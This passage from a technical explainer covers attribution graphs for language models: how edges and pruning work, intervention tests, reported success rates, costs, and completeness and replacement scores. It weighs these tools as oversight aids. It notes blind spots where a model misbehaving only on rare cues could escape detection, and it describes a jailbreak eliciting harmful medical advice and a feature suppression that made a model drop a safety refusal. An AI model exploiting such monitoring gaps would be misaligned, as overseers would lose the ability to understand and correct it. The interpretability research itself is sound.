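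Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. For example, $x^2$ and $2x + 3$ both equal 9 when $x$ is 3, but when $x$ is 4 they equal 16 and 11. Someone who saw only the value at 3 could not tell which function produced it. To test whether the local model uses the same mechanism as the language model, researchers have to change something inside both and compare the effects.

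### Calculating the edges

The graph for a prompt has four kinds of node: the input tokens, the features active at each position, the errors, and the possible next tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of the method that by default includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder doesn't account for it.

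With attention patterns and normalisation held fixed, the only non-linear step left in the local model is each feature's threshold. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The edge from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ is therefore the source's activity times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For two features the weight is

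$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{T} J^{\ell}\, e_t$$

where $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes to layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read. The sum takes in every layer that the source writes to before the target reads. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ adds up all the routes by which a vector can travel from the source's position to the target's. At each layer, a route can either stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or pass through an attention head, which copies part of it to another position. If a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the word "Digital", the route carries 0.7 times whatever the head copies from there. When the two features are at the same position and no attention head is involved, the formula reduces to the one that Dunefsky and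 colleagues used, summed over the layers.

Because all of these steps are linear, a feature's preactivation $h_t$ is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three nodes feed a feature that promotes words beginning with D. The first has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so its edge is 2. The second has an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.2, so its edge is −0.6. The third is an error node with an edge of 0.3. The edges add up to 1.7, and if the feature's threshold is 1, the total is above it, so the feature's activity is 1.7. The graph accounts for all of this activity, although 0.3 of it comes from a node that nobody can interpret.

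The same decomposition works with per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google that takes images as well as text.

The edges belong to this prompt alone, because both the source's activity and the attention patterns would differ on another one.

Researchers find all the edges into a node with one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how earlier quantities affect a later one. They repeat this for every feature and output they want to explain. To save time and memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does this for only the 7,500 most influential features. Making a graph then takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

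### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues decide which nodes to keep by estimating how much each one influences the output along every path through the graph.

They first replace each edge with its absolute value, so that pushing a feature down counts as much as pushing it up. They then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, which turns each edge into a share of its target's input. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

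$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The entries of $A$ are the direct connections. Those of $A^2$ cover all the two-step paths, because multiplying the matrix by itself multiplies the two shares along each path and adds the results for every possible node in the middle. $A^3$ covers the three-step paths, and so on. Edges only run forward through the model, so the series stops once no longer path exists, and the formula on the right gives the total without adding up the terms one by one.

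Suppose an output node gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from feature G, and the token "Digital" supplies 50% of F's input and 25% of G's. The token's influence on the output is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$, although no edge connects them. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, the calculation weights each by its probability.

The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target node's input by that node's influence, and keep the top edges that together make up about 98% of the total score. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For one acronym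 prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. But many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Influence is useful for ranking nodes but doesn't measure their net effect, because it adds up absolute values. If a feature raises the probability of "DAG" along one path and lowers it equally along another, the two effects cancel out in the local model, but the feature still ranks high. A reader has to check the signed edges to see the direction of each node's effect.

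Dunefsky and colleagues instead pruned step by step. They began with one late feature, kept only its largest contributors, found the largest contributors to each of those, and merged the strongest paths into a circuit. Pruning this way can drop a node that matters through many weak paths, because each path may be too weak to be kept. Adding up all the paths before pruning avoids this problem.

### Grouping features into supernodes

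Researchers label the remaining features by looking at the texts on which each is most active and the tokens it promotes. Features in the early and late layers are the easiest to label, because early ones often respond to a particular word and late ones often promote one. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues found that people labeled features more reliably than their automated system did, but people also made mistakes. In one case, they mislabeled a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as responding to any sum ending in 5.

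The graph for the acronym has three features active on the word "Digital", which respond to it in different cases and contexts. The researchers combine them into one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three promote the same later features. They prefer groups whose members promote each other and push later features in the same direction, but the choice depends on what they want to explain. When they traced how 18L completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they put a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan" into the Michael Jordan group, because it was active on his name in that prompt.

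Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no single method could produce all the groups they needed. Later in 2025, Hanna and colleagues still described the grouping as highly manual. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work. As long as people group by judgement, two researchers could draw noticeably different diagrams from the same attribution graph.

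### The graph for "DAG"

The simplified graph for the acronym has three main paths, which begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads from features for the word to features that promote its first letter in the right position. The researchers label these features by what they promote, with an underscore for any other letter, so "say D_" promotes an acronym that starts with D. These features then connect to "say DAG" features and to the output, partly through others such as "say DA_". Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry there without any MLP layer in between.

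Two other groups account for the form of the answer. One is active when the text is partway through an acronym, and the other when an acronym starts with N. Both promote "DAG", which fits with the N already being in the prompt.

The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not explain. So a word can look unimportant in an attribution graph because the graph does not show its role.

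### Testing the graph on the original model

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers change the activity of some features, add the resulting change to the original model's MLP outputs, and check whether later features and the answer respond as the graph predicts.

A cross-layer feature complicates this because it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 3's activity partly depends on layer 2's. If researchers added the feature's output at both layers as the model ran, they would count part of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead use constrained patching, in which they compute the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run freely from there. They also keep the attention patterns from the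 original run, so the test cannot show how the change would have affected attention.

In the acronym experiment, the researchers multiplied the activity of every feature in a group by −1, one group at a time. Suppressing each word's features also suppressed the features for its first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" reduced the activity of "say DA_", as expected if that group combines the two letters.

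Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" barely affected the answer. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this was partly because the "say _A" group had only one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and because "say _A" influences the answer only indirectly. The answer did change when they multiplied the activity of "say _A" by −5.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Because the edges are linear and attention is frozen, a direct edge from one feature to another is almost certain to pass the test, and is guaranteed to pass if the researchers hold the outputs fixed up to the layer where the second feature reads its input. The fall in the first-letter features is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right, at least where the edge between the groups is direct. The more informative results are indirect effects, where changing one feature alters a second, which then alters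 a third or the answer.

The researchers' choices also make a successful result more likely. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues selected the range of layers that reduced the answer's score the most. They often had to push features well past zero to change the answer, perhaps because the chosen features carry only part of the mechanism. A successful prediction is weaker evidence when the strength and range were chosen afterwards rather than fixed beforehand.

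Tests like these can still help distinguish between competing explanations of how a model reached an answer. In the graph for Michael Jordan's sport, one path ran from "plays" and "sport" to the names of sports in general, and another ran from his name to basketball. Suppressing the group of features on either path had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other group. We would expect this if the two paths run in parallel, but not if one group acts mainly through the other.

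Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap of Texas for California on Gemma-2-2B, which originally gave "Austin" a probability of 44% on the Dallas prompt. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their activity on a matching prompt about Oakland, holding these changes from layer 16 to layer 21. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. The need for such large changes suggests that the features they labelled "Texas" and "California" carry only part of the model's information about either state.

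## For how many prompts did the graphs give an explanation, and at what cost?

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. They counted a prompt as a success if they learned something interesting about how the model reached its answer. They chose the examples in their paper from these successes and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even in these cases, they say, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

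### Where the figure comes from

The researchers who built the method also judged the graphs. They do not report the number of prompts, list the failures, define "satisfying" or include ratings by outside readers. The closest they come to a criterion is describing the failures as cases where they could not arrive at a satisfactory description of the mechanism behind a behaviour. Other readers might have applied a lower or higher standard.

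The missing prompt count matters because success on a quarter of 40 prompts is much weaker evidence than success on a quarter of 400. If the team had drawn 40 prompts at random and succeeded on ten, the true share could plausibly lie between 14% and 40%. They did not draw the prompts at random, so the uncertainty is larger and can't be calculated with the usual formulas.

It is also unclear whether the choice of prompts made the figure too high or too low. The team says it focused the paper on prompts simple enough to avoid the method's worst problems, and if it favoured such prompts from the start, the figure is too high for prompts in general. But researchers also look for puzzling behaviour, which is harder to explain than the next word of a stock phrase, and choosing prompts for that reason would lower the figure.

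The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effect of changing them, and tried to run these experiments only after choosing a case. This makes the published successes more trustworthy, because the team should not have picked cases based on whether the experiments worked.

"A quarter of prompts" means that for about one prompt in four, the researchers could explain the token they had chosen. This figure can't be converted into a share of ordinary use. Each graph explains one output token, so a 300-token reply would need 300 graphs, and most of those tokens would be of no interest.

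### The prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues list six kinds of prompt on which their graphs fail to give insight.

| Kind of prompt | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The model reasons over several sentences or paragraphs | A graph covers one output token, and often no single token is the crucial one |
| The prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens | The team had not scaled its software further, and long prompts can produce more complicated graphs |
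| The answer takes many internal steps | Tracing loses information at each step, and the losses compound |
| The prompt contains obscure names or disguised wording | The transcoder is less likely to have the relevant features, so error nodes dominate the graph |
| The researcher wants to know why the model did *not* do something | By default, a graph leaves out inactive features and the reasons for their inactivity |
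| The answer repeats an earlier word | The graph shows only a direct edge from that word to the output |

The method therefore works best on short prompts about familiar subjects, where the answer takes few steps and depends on one token. Many requests to language models don't fit this description. For example, a request to summarise a ten-page contract is too long, and no single token of the summary contains the answer. In 2025, the success rate on such requests would have been close to zero, regardless of the rate on the prompts the team tried.

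The row on obscure names and disguised wording is the most worrying for an overseer, because a model that misbehaves only on a rare cue would be responding to the kind of input for which the transcoder may have no features.

The row about things the model did not do also matters for safety. Lindsey and colleagues could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. The graph linked the two chemicals to features for the danger of mixing them, then to features for harmful requests, and then to a refusal. When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the model wrote the advertisement. If a model complies with a request it should have refused, the cause may be that features like these stayed inactive, and the graph does not show inactive features. A researcher can find the missing features by comparing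 the prompt with a similar one that activates them, but only if they can think of a suitable one.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The method works well on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, the Texas features combine with a group of features for capital cities to promote "Austin". Some features in that group respond to the idea of a capital in several languages. One of these is active on a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong province.

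Besides swapping Texas for California, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital. The two halves of the question therefore affect the answer separately, as the graph predicts. The researchers also swapped in places that are not US states, but this took larger changes, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

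The experiments show that the Texas step exists and affects the answer, but not how much the shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributes to the answer when nobody intervenes on the model. Even this example, the simplest, also has a part that nobody has explained. The researchers found a feature that makes "Austin" *less* likely in exactly those contexts where it is the likely next word. They often see such features in the late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but they are uncertain about the features' exact role and don't know why they are so common.

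### Planning a rhyme

In the second case, Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a rhyming couplet and followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had wrongly expected it to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

The researchers found important parts of the circuit on the line break before the second line. Features for rhyming with "it" were active at the end of the first line, and they contributed to features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break. These features promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons. This is what we would expect if the model had already picked its last word and was writing towards it.

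Lindsey and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green" at one token after another. The change affected the last word only when they made it on the line break.
- They suppressed the "rabbit" features while the model was still partway through the line, and it chose a different transition, one that suited "habit".
- They let the model rewrite the whole line after such a change, and it restructured the line to reach the new last word.
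- They added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. In one of the printed examples, adding "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare".

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacks features for the planned words in the other half, or the model does not always plan. This matters to an overseer because the method would miss about half of the plans in the first case but might miss none in the second. The graphs don't show which explanation is right, because a plan that the transcoder has no features for would end up in the error nodes.

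The 70% figure shows that adding a word at the line break usually steers the line, but it too leaves open how often the model puts a word there by itself. The plans were also single words. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could represent more complex plans, and they do not know how the model would combine features to represent them.

### A diagnosis, and one that stayed unclear

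In the third case, the prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, which are both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

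The prompt doesn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active. According to the graph, the pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features then promoted features for other symptoms of preeclampsia. The graph also contained features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of that disorder.

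The explanation identifies the main step that the model did not write down. It leaves out many other medical features that were active at the same time, some with no clear bearing on the diagnosis. The researchers also describe the case as a textbook one with an obvious leading candidate.

There are graphs for three similar prompts, and the last shows how an explanation can fall short. The prompt describes a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. The graph contains features for heart failure, which receive input from the breathlessness and swollen ankles. It also contains features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but these receive only weak input from the listed symptoms.

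Asking about chest pain makes sense here because it is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two diagnoses this way or was influenced by how dangerous one of them is. An overseer could not learn from this graph why the model chose the question, though a less demanding reader might have called it satisfying because all the labels and most of the edges are sensible.

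### What others found with open tools

Other groups have since rebuilt the method for models whose weights anyone can download. Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* library first supported two small models, one from Google and one from Meta, and later a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released its own library. Lindsey and colleagues say in the joint report of August 2025 that these replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, but they had some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. The behaviours were often less "exciting" than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku because the models were smaller.

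One new finding concerns ambiguous sentences. In "Because the suspect changed the file", "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". Hanna and Mueller found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model has features that track where clauses end, and that changing these features changes how the model continues the sentence.

Results on rhyme were harder to interpret. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", the small models seemed to combine dedicated rhyme features with others that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The joint report leaves open whether the models reach a rhyme by combining several imprecise features or whether the transcoder has split one rhyme feature into pieces, in which case the explanation partly describes the transcoder rather than the model.

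Goodfire, an interpretability company, chose a task that other researchers had already partly explained using other methods. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 Small, reaching 59% token accuracy. It then made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that compare the two years by suppressing numbers below the starting year's last two digits and promoting larger ones.

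Goodfire collected the 16 features with the strongest effects on each of the ten most likely answers, then hand-picked those with clear or interesting interpretations. The most influential feature for the answer "18" responds to the later years in texts full of dates, including a year in Roman numerals. In this task it mainly promotes numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature has an effect only when the starting year is between 6 and 14. These features act as narrower rules than the general comparison that the neurons in the earlier work perform, and some of the rules are wrong for part of the range.

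The joint report suggests that sparse training favours features which apply to few inputs, and that looking at graphs for many starting years together might show a more general mechanism. Goodfire's result is encouraging in that the method found features relevant to the task without prior knowledge of it. But someone with only this graph would have described the mechanism differently from the researchers who studied the neurons.

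None of these groups reports a success rate. Goodfire made its graph for one prompt, and the joint report describes selected findings. By August 2025, users of Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs. Those graphs would be a far better basis for an estimate than one team's impression, but the joint report does not include a count of how many explained anything. The figure of a quarter is therefore the only success rate in this work, and it applies to a single model.

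### Hours of reading

Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though the follow-up experiments can take longer. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

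The published diagrams make the work look easier than it is, because the researchers had already pruned the graphs heavily and labelled the features. A reader who starts from an unlabelled graph ten times as large may need over an hour just to understand it, and for longer or more complex prompts, understanding "can be out of reach entirely".

These times do not include work on graphs that gave no satisfying explanation. If a researcher spends two hours on every graph and one in four gives a satisfying explanation, each explanation takes eight hours. At one hour per token, a reply of 300 tokens would take 300 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks. That is an overestimate, because many tokens need no explanation and a reader would see the same features repeatedly. Even if it took a tenth of that time, people could read graphs for only a tiny sample of a deployed model's output.

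### Training compute

Training the transcoder, which researchers do before making the first graph, also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ floating-point operations for the open model with 2 billion parameters and $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ for the one with 9 billion.

The larger model has 4.5 times as many parameters, but its transcoder needs about 18 times as much computation. This is partly because the estimate assumes 2.5 times as many features and larger models tend to have more layers for each feature to write to.

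Transcoders for small open models are fairly cheap to train. Based on the training times Ameisen and colleagues estimate, the smaller transcoder would cost about $630 and the larger one about $11,400 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. The estimates don't cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had six times as many features as the larger one.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that this cost is spread over all the prompts that people go on to study. But reading time grows with the number of prompts, because someone has to read each new graph. Reading a hundred graphs at two hours each would take a specialist 200 hours, which at these prices would probably cost more than either transcoder. More computing power alone would therefore not make it practical to explain many prompts.

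### Letting a language model do the reading

In 2026, researchers began using other language models for the whole process of reading the graphs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline that takes a set of prompts and returns a circuit whose parts already have descriptions. It traces the original model's MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, so it doesn't require training a transcoder. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that circuits made of neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder.

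For each neuron in the circuit, the pipeline scores how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron pushes the model toward or away from each likely answer. It groups neurons that score similarly on both. One language model then writes several descriptions of each group, and a second model predicts the group's scores using only a description and the text. The pipeline keeps the description whose predictions best match the real scores.

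Arora and colleagues used these two measurements because the usual evidence for a label, the text around the point where a unit is active, can be misleading. They traced activity back to the input for 128 randomly chosen neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. The eight preceding tokens explained this activity well only in the first three layers.

The researchers tested the pipeline on questions like the one about Dallas and compared human-written and model-written descriptions of eight groups of neurons. The scores are correlations between predicted and real values, where 1 is a perfect match.

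| What the description covers | Written by people | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Which input tokens activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which answers the group promotes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language models did as well as people on the first task and better on the second. The comparison probably overstates their performance, because the pipeline picks each description by the same score that the comparison uses. They also did clearly worse on one important group, which promotes "Austin". Their description of its inputs scored 0.44, while the human one scored 0.67.

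Grouping remains the weaker step. On a standard measure of how well separated groups are, which runs from −1 to 1, the pipeline's grouping scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. It did better than simpler methods and almost never combined neurons with opposite effects on the answers, but the groups still overlap heavily. A person also has to choose the number of groups, which determines how many steps the explanation appears to have.

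Arora and colleagues also applied the pipeline to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training should prevent. This one got the model to give harmful medical advice. The pipeline found groups of neurons responsible for the behaviour, and the researchers could steer the model by changing them. This test is closer to what an overseer needs than a question about state capitals, because nobody had mapped the circuit beforehand.

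The scores measure how well a description predicts the behaviour of one group of neurons, whereas the one-quarter figure rests on a judgement of whether all the descriptions together explain the answer. A pipeline like this one could make that judgement less work to repeat by producing labelled graphs for thousands of randomly chosen prompts and leaving people to rate a sample of them.

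## How much of a single computation does a graph account for?

Researchers can calculate how much of a model's work on a prompt runs through features, though whether a graph gives a satisfying explanation is a matter of judgement. The strictest measure Ameisen and colleagues use replaces the original MLP layers with the transcoder and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Their more lenient measures track how far the transcoder's estimates are from the original MLP outputs and how much of each graph depends on error nodes.

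### The same answer without the MLP layers

The 50% match between 18L and its replacement model comes from this test, which is the strictest. The prompts are short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. One prompt ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and 18L continues it with "coupled".

Leaving out 18L's most confident predictions makes the test harder, but the researchers also left out its wrong predictions, which probably makes it easier. When a model is wrong, it often has several close candidates, and a small error can change their order. The 50% therefore applies to moderately difficult text that the model predicts correctly, not to text in general.

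Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can change the answer. 18L has no MLP in its first layer, so the transcoder has to imitate 17 layers in a row. If each layer had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, about half of the answers would stay the same ($0.96^{17} \approx 0.50$). A transcoder could therefore do well at each layer taken alone and still have a match rate of only 50%.

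The test is also lenient because it compares only the top tokens. If 18L gives "coupled" a probability of 70% and the replacement model gives it 25%, the two still match as long as the replacement model gives no other token more than 25%. KL divergence is a finer measure. It compares the two models' probabilities for every token and is zero only when those probabilities are identical.

Match rates rose with the size of the transcoder, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones.

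### Reconstruction error

A more forgiving test gives the transcoder the original model's activity at every layer, so that errors cannot build up, and measures how far its estimates are from the original MLP outputs. *Cross-Layer TopK* defines a common version of this measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, as

$$\mathrm{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|y^{\ell} - \bar{y}^{\ell}\|^2\big]}$$

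where $y^{\ell}$ is the MLP output at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate and $\bar{y}^{\ell}$ is the average output. The result is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for an estimate no better than always guessing the average.

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The error was almost twice as high for Haiku even though its transcoder had three times as many features in total and used 235 per token, compared with 88 for 18L. Larger transcoders reduced the error on both models, but Haiku was clearly harder to imitate.

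More recent results on open models are in the same range or worse. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports an average error of 27% on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, using 360 active features per token. When every layer had ten active features, the error was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Letting the transcoder use a different number of features at each layer lowered the error in the middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Since the middle layers tend to hold the more abstract features, the average probably understates how much is missing from the part of the model that an overseer would most want to read.

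### Two scores for a graph

Error nodes make every graph match the model's exact output, so Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on those nodes.

The **completeness score** is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. If $w_t$ is the influence of node $t$ and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, the score is

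$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The **replacement score** follows every path from the output back to where it starts, which is either a token or an error node. It is the share of the total influence that starts at tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence of tokens}}{\text{influence of tokens} + \text{influence of error nodes}}$$

Suppose a small graph has one output, one feature F and one token. The output takes 0.75 of its input from F and 0.25 from an error node. F takes 0.8 of its input from the token and 0.2 from another error node.

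The only path from the token to the output runs through F, so the token's influence is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.60$. The remaining influence comes from the error nodes, 0.25 directly and $0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.15$ through F. The replacement score is 0.60.

For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.75. The weighted shares add up to $1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 1.35$ and the weights to 1.75, so the score is $1.35/1.75 \approx 0.77$. This counts only the nodes that receive input. A program that also counted the token and the two error nodes, and treated them as fully explained because no error flows into them, would give $2.35/2.75 \approx 0.85$. The choice of which nodes to count can therefore move the completeness score by several points, while the replacement score stays at 0.60.

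The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit. F counts as 80% explained even though a quarter of what reaches the output never passes through it. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as the computation gets longer. If every node takes 80% of its input from features or tokens, the completeness score is 0.80 regardless of the number of steps. The replacement score is 0.64 after two steps and 0.33 after five, because a fifth of the remaining influence traces to error nodes at each step. The graph of a long computation could therefore have a high completeness score even though most of the influence comes from error nodes.

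### Scores for real graphs

Ameisen and colleagues report scores for one prompt, a stock phrase from patent letters that 18L completes with "telephone". The graph built with the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The two methods explain nearly the same share of each node's input, but the per-layer graph is much harder to follow from start to finish.

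Path length probably explains most of this difference. On another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If the telephone graphs had similar path lengths, the rule above would predict replacement scores of about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the actual scores. The match may be partly luck, since the path lengths come from a different prompt.

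The scores of 0.80 and 0.61 come from a single graph that the researchers linked as an illustration. They also computed averages over 260 prompts, but show them only in plots. Those averages are for graphs before pruning, while the linked examples are pruned. According to the plots, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

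Teams working on open models have since published numerical averages. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores for GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 20–30% of the variance unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* reports averages over 100 prompts for the larger Qwen model.

| Model and transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
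|---|---|---|
| 18L, cross-layer (one prompt) | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18L, per-layer (the same prompt) | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer (*CLT-Forge*) | about 0.95 | about 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer (*Cross-Layer TopK*) | 0.90 | 0.62 |

These rows differ in their prompts, numbers of active features and possibly how the scores were calculated, so they can't be used to rank the transcoders. They suggest, though, that the smallest models are the easiest to trace. On Qwen3-8B-Base, 38% of the influence still leads back to error nodes, even with a transcoder designed to improve these scores.

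### What earns credit

Both scores count a feature fully even if no one can say what it responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out an extreme case. They build attribution graphs from the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, and the replacement score approaches 1.0 as they keep more neurons. A graph with every neuron has no errors, but it is no easier to understand than the original model. A replacement score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active features and some evidence that people can interpret them.

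The scores also use absolute values, which can make error nodes look less important than they are. Suppose one feature adds 5 to a node's input, another subtracts 4, and an error node adds 1. The absolute values sum to 10, and the features supply 9 of that, so the node counts as 90% explained. But the features nearly cancel, so the node's actual input is 2, and half of that comes from the error node.

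Leaving attention patterns unexplained does not lower the scores either, because neither the numerator nor the denominator includes the computation of those patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in their transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method does badly, not as goals in themselves. The second use would help an overseer, because a low replacement score is a clear reason not to rely on a graph, although a high score is much weaker evidence that the graph is reliable.

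### When the measures disagree

A transcoder that imitates the MLP layers more closely often does better on every measure. In the joint report on open models, Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were highly correlated among transcoders of the same design, but that the relationship changed from one design to another.

For example, they tried adding a "skip connection", a direct linear route from an MLP layer's input to the transcoder's estimate of its output. On GPT-2 this lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not improve the replacement score. They attribute this to the skip connection passing on whatever it receives, including errors from earlier layers. Anything the skip connection gets right lowers the reconstruction error, but only the part that came from features raises the replacement score.

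They also trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further, to make the whole replacement model predict text more like the original. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, a large improvement on the strictest kind of test. The unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The replacement model now matched the original's outputs better, but its graphs were slightly harder to trace.

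Shabalin and Piotrowski found an even larger disagreement on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero. Without any training, this gave more error than guessing the average. They then trained a single linear map to correct each layer's output. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error was still much higher. They got the same result on other models.

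They conclude that some of the structure transcoders reproduce has no bearing on the model's behaviour. If so, a reconstruction error of 20% may overstate how much of the relevant computation is missing. But such a test measures only effects on predictions for the texts it uses. Some of the activity that seemed not to matter could still matter on rare inputs, where an overseer would expect a hidden mechanism to appear.

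However, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the range people usually work in, the neurons' graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from one widely used family of transcoders, though not lower than those from another.

### What pruning costs

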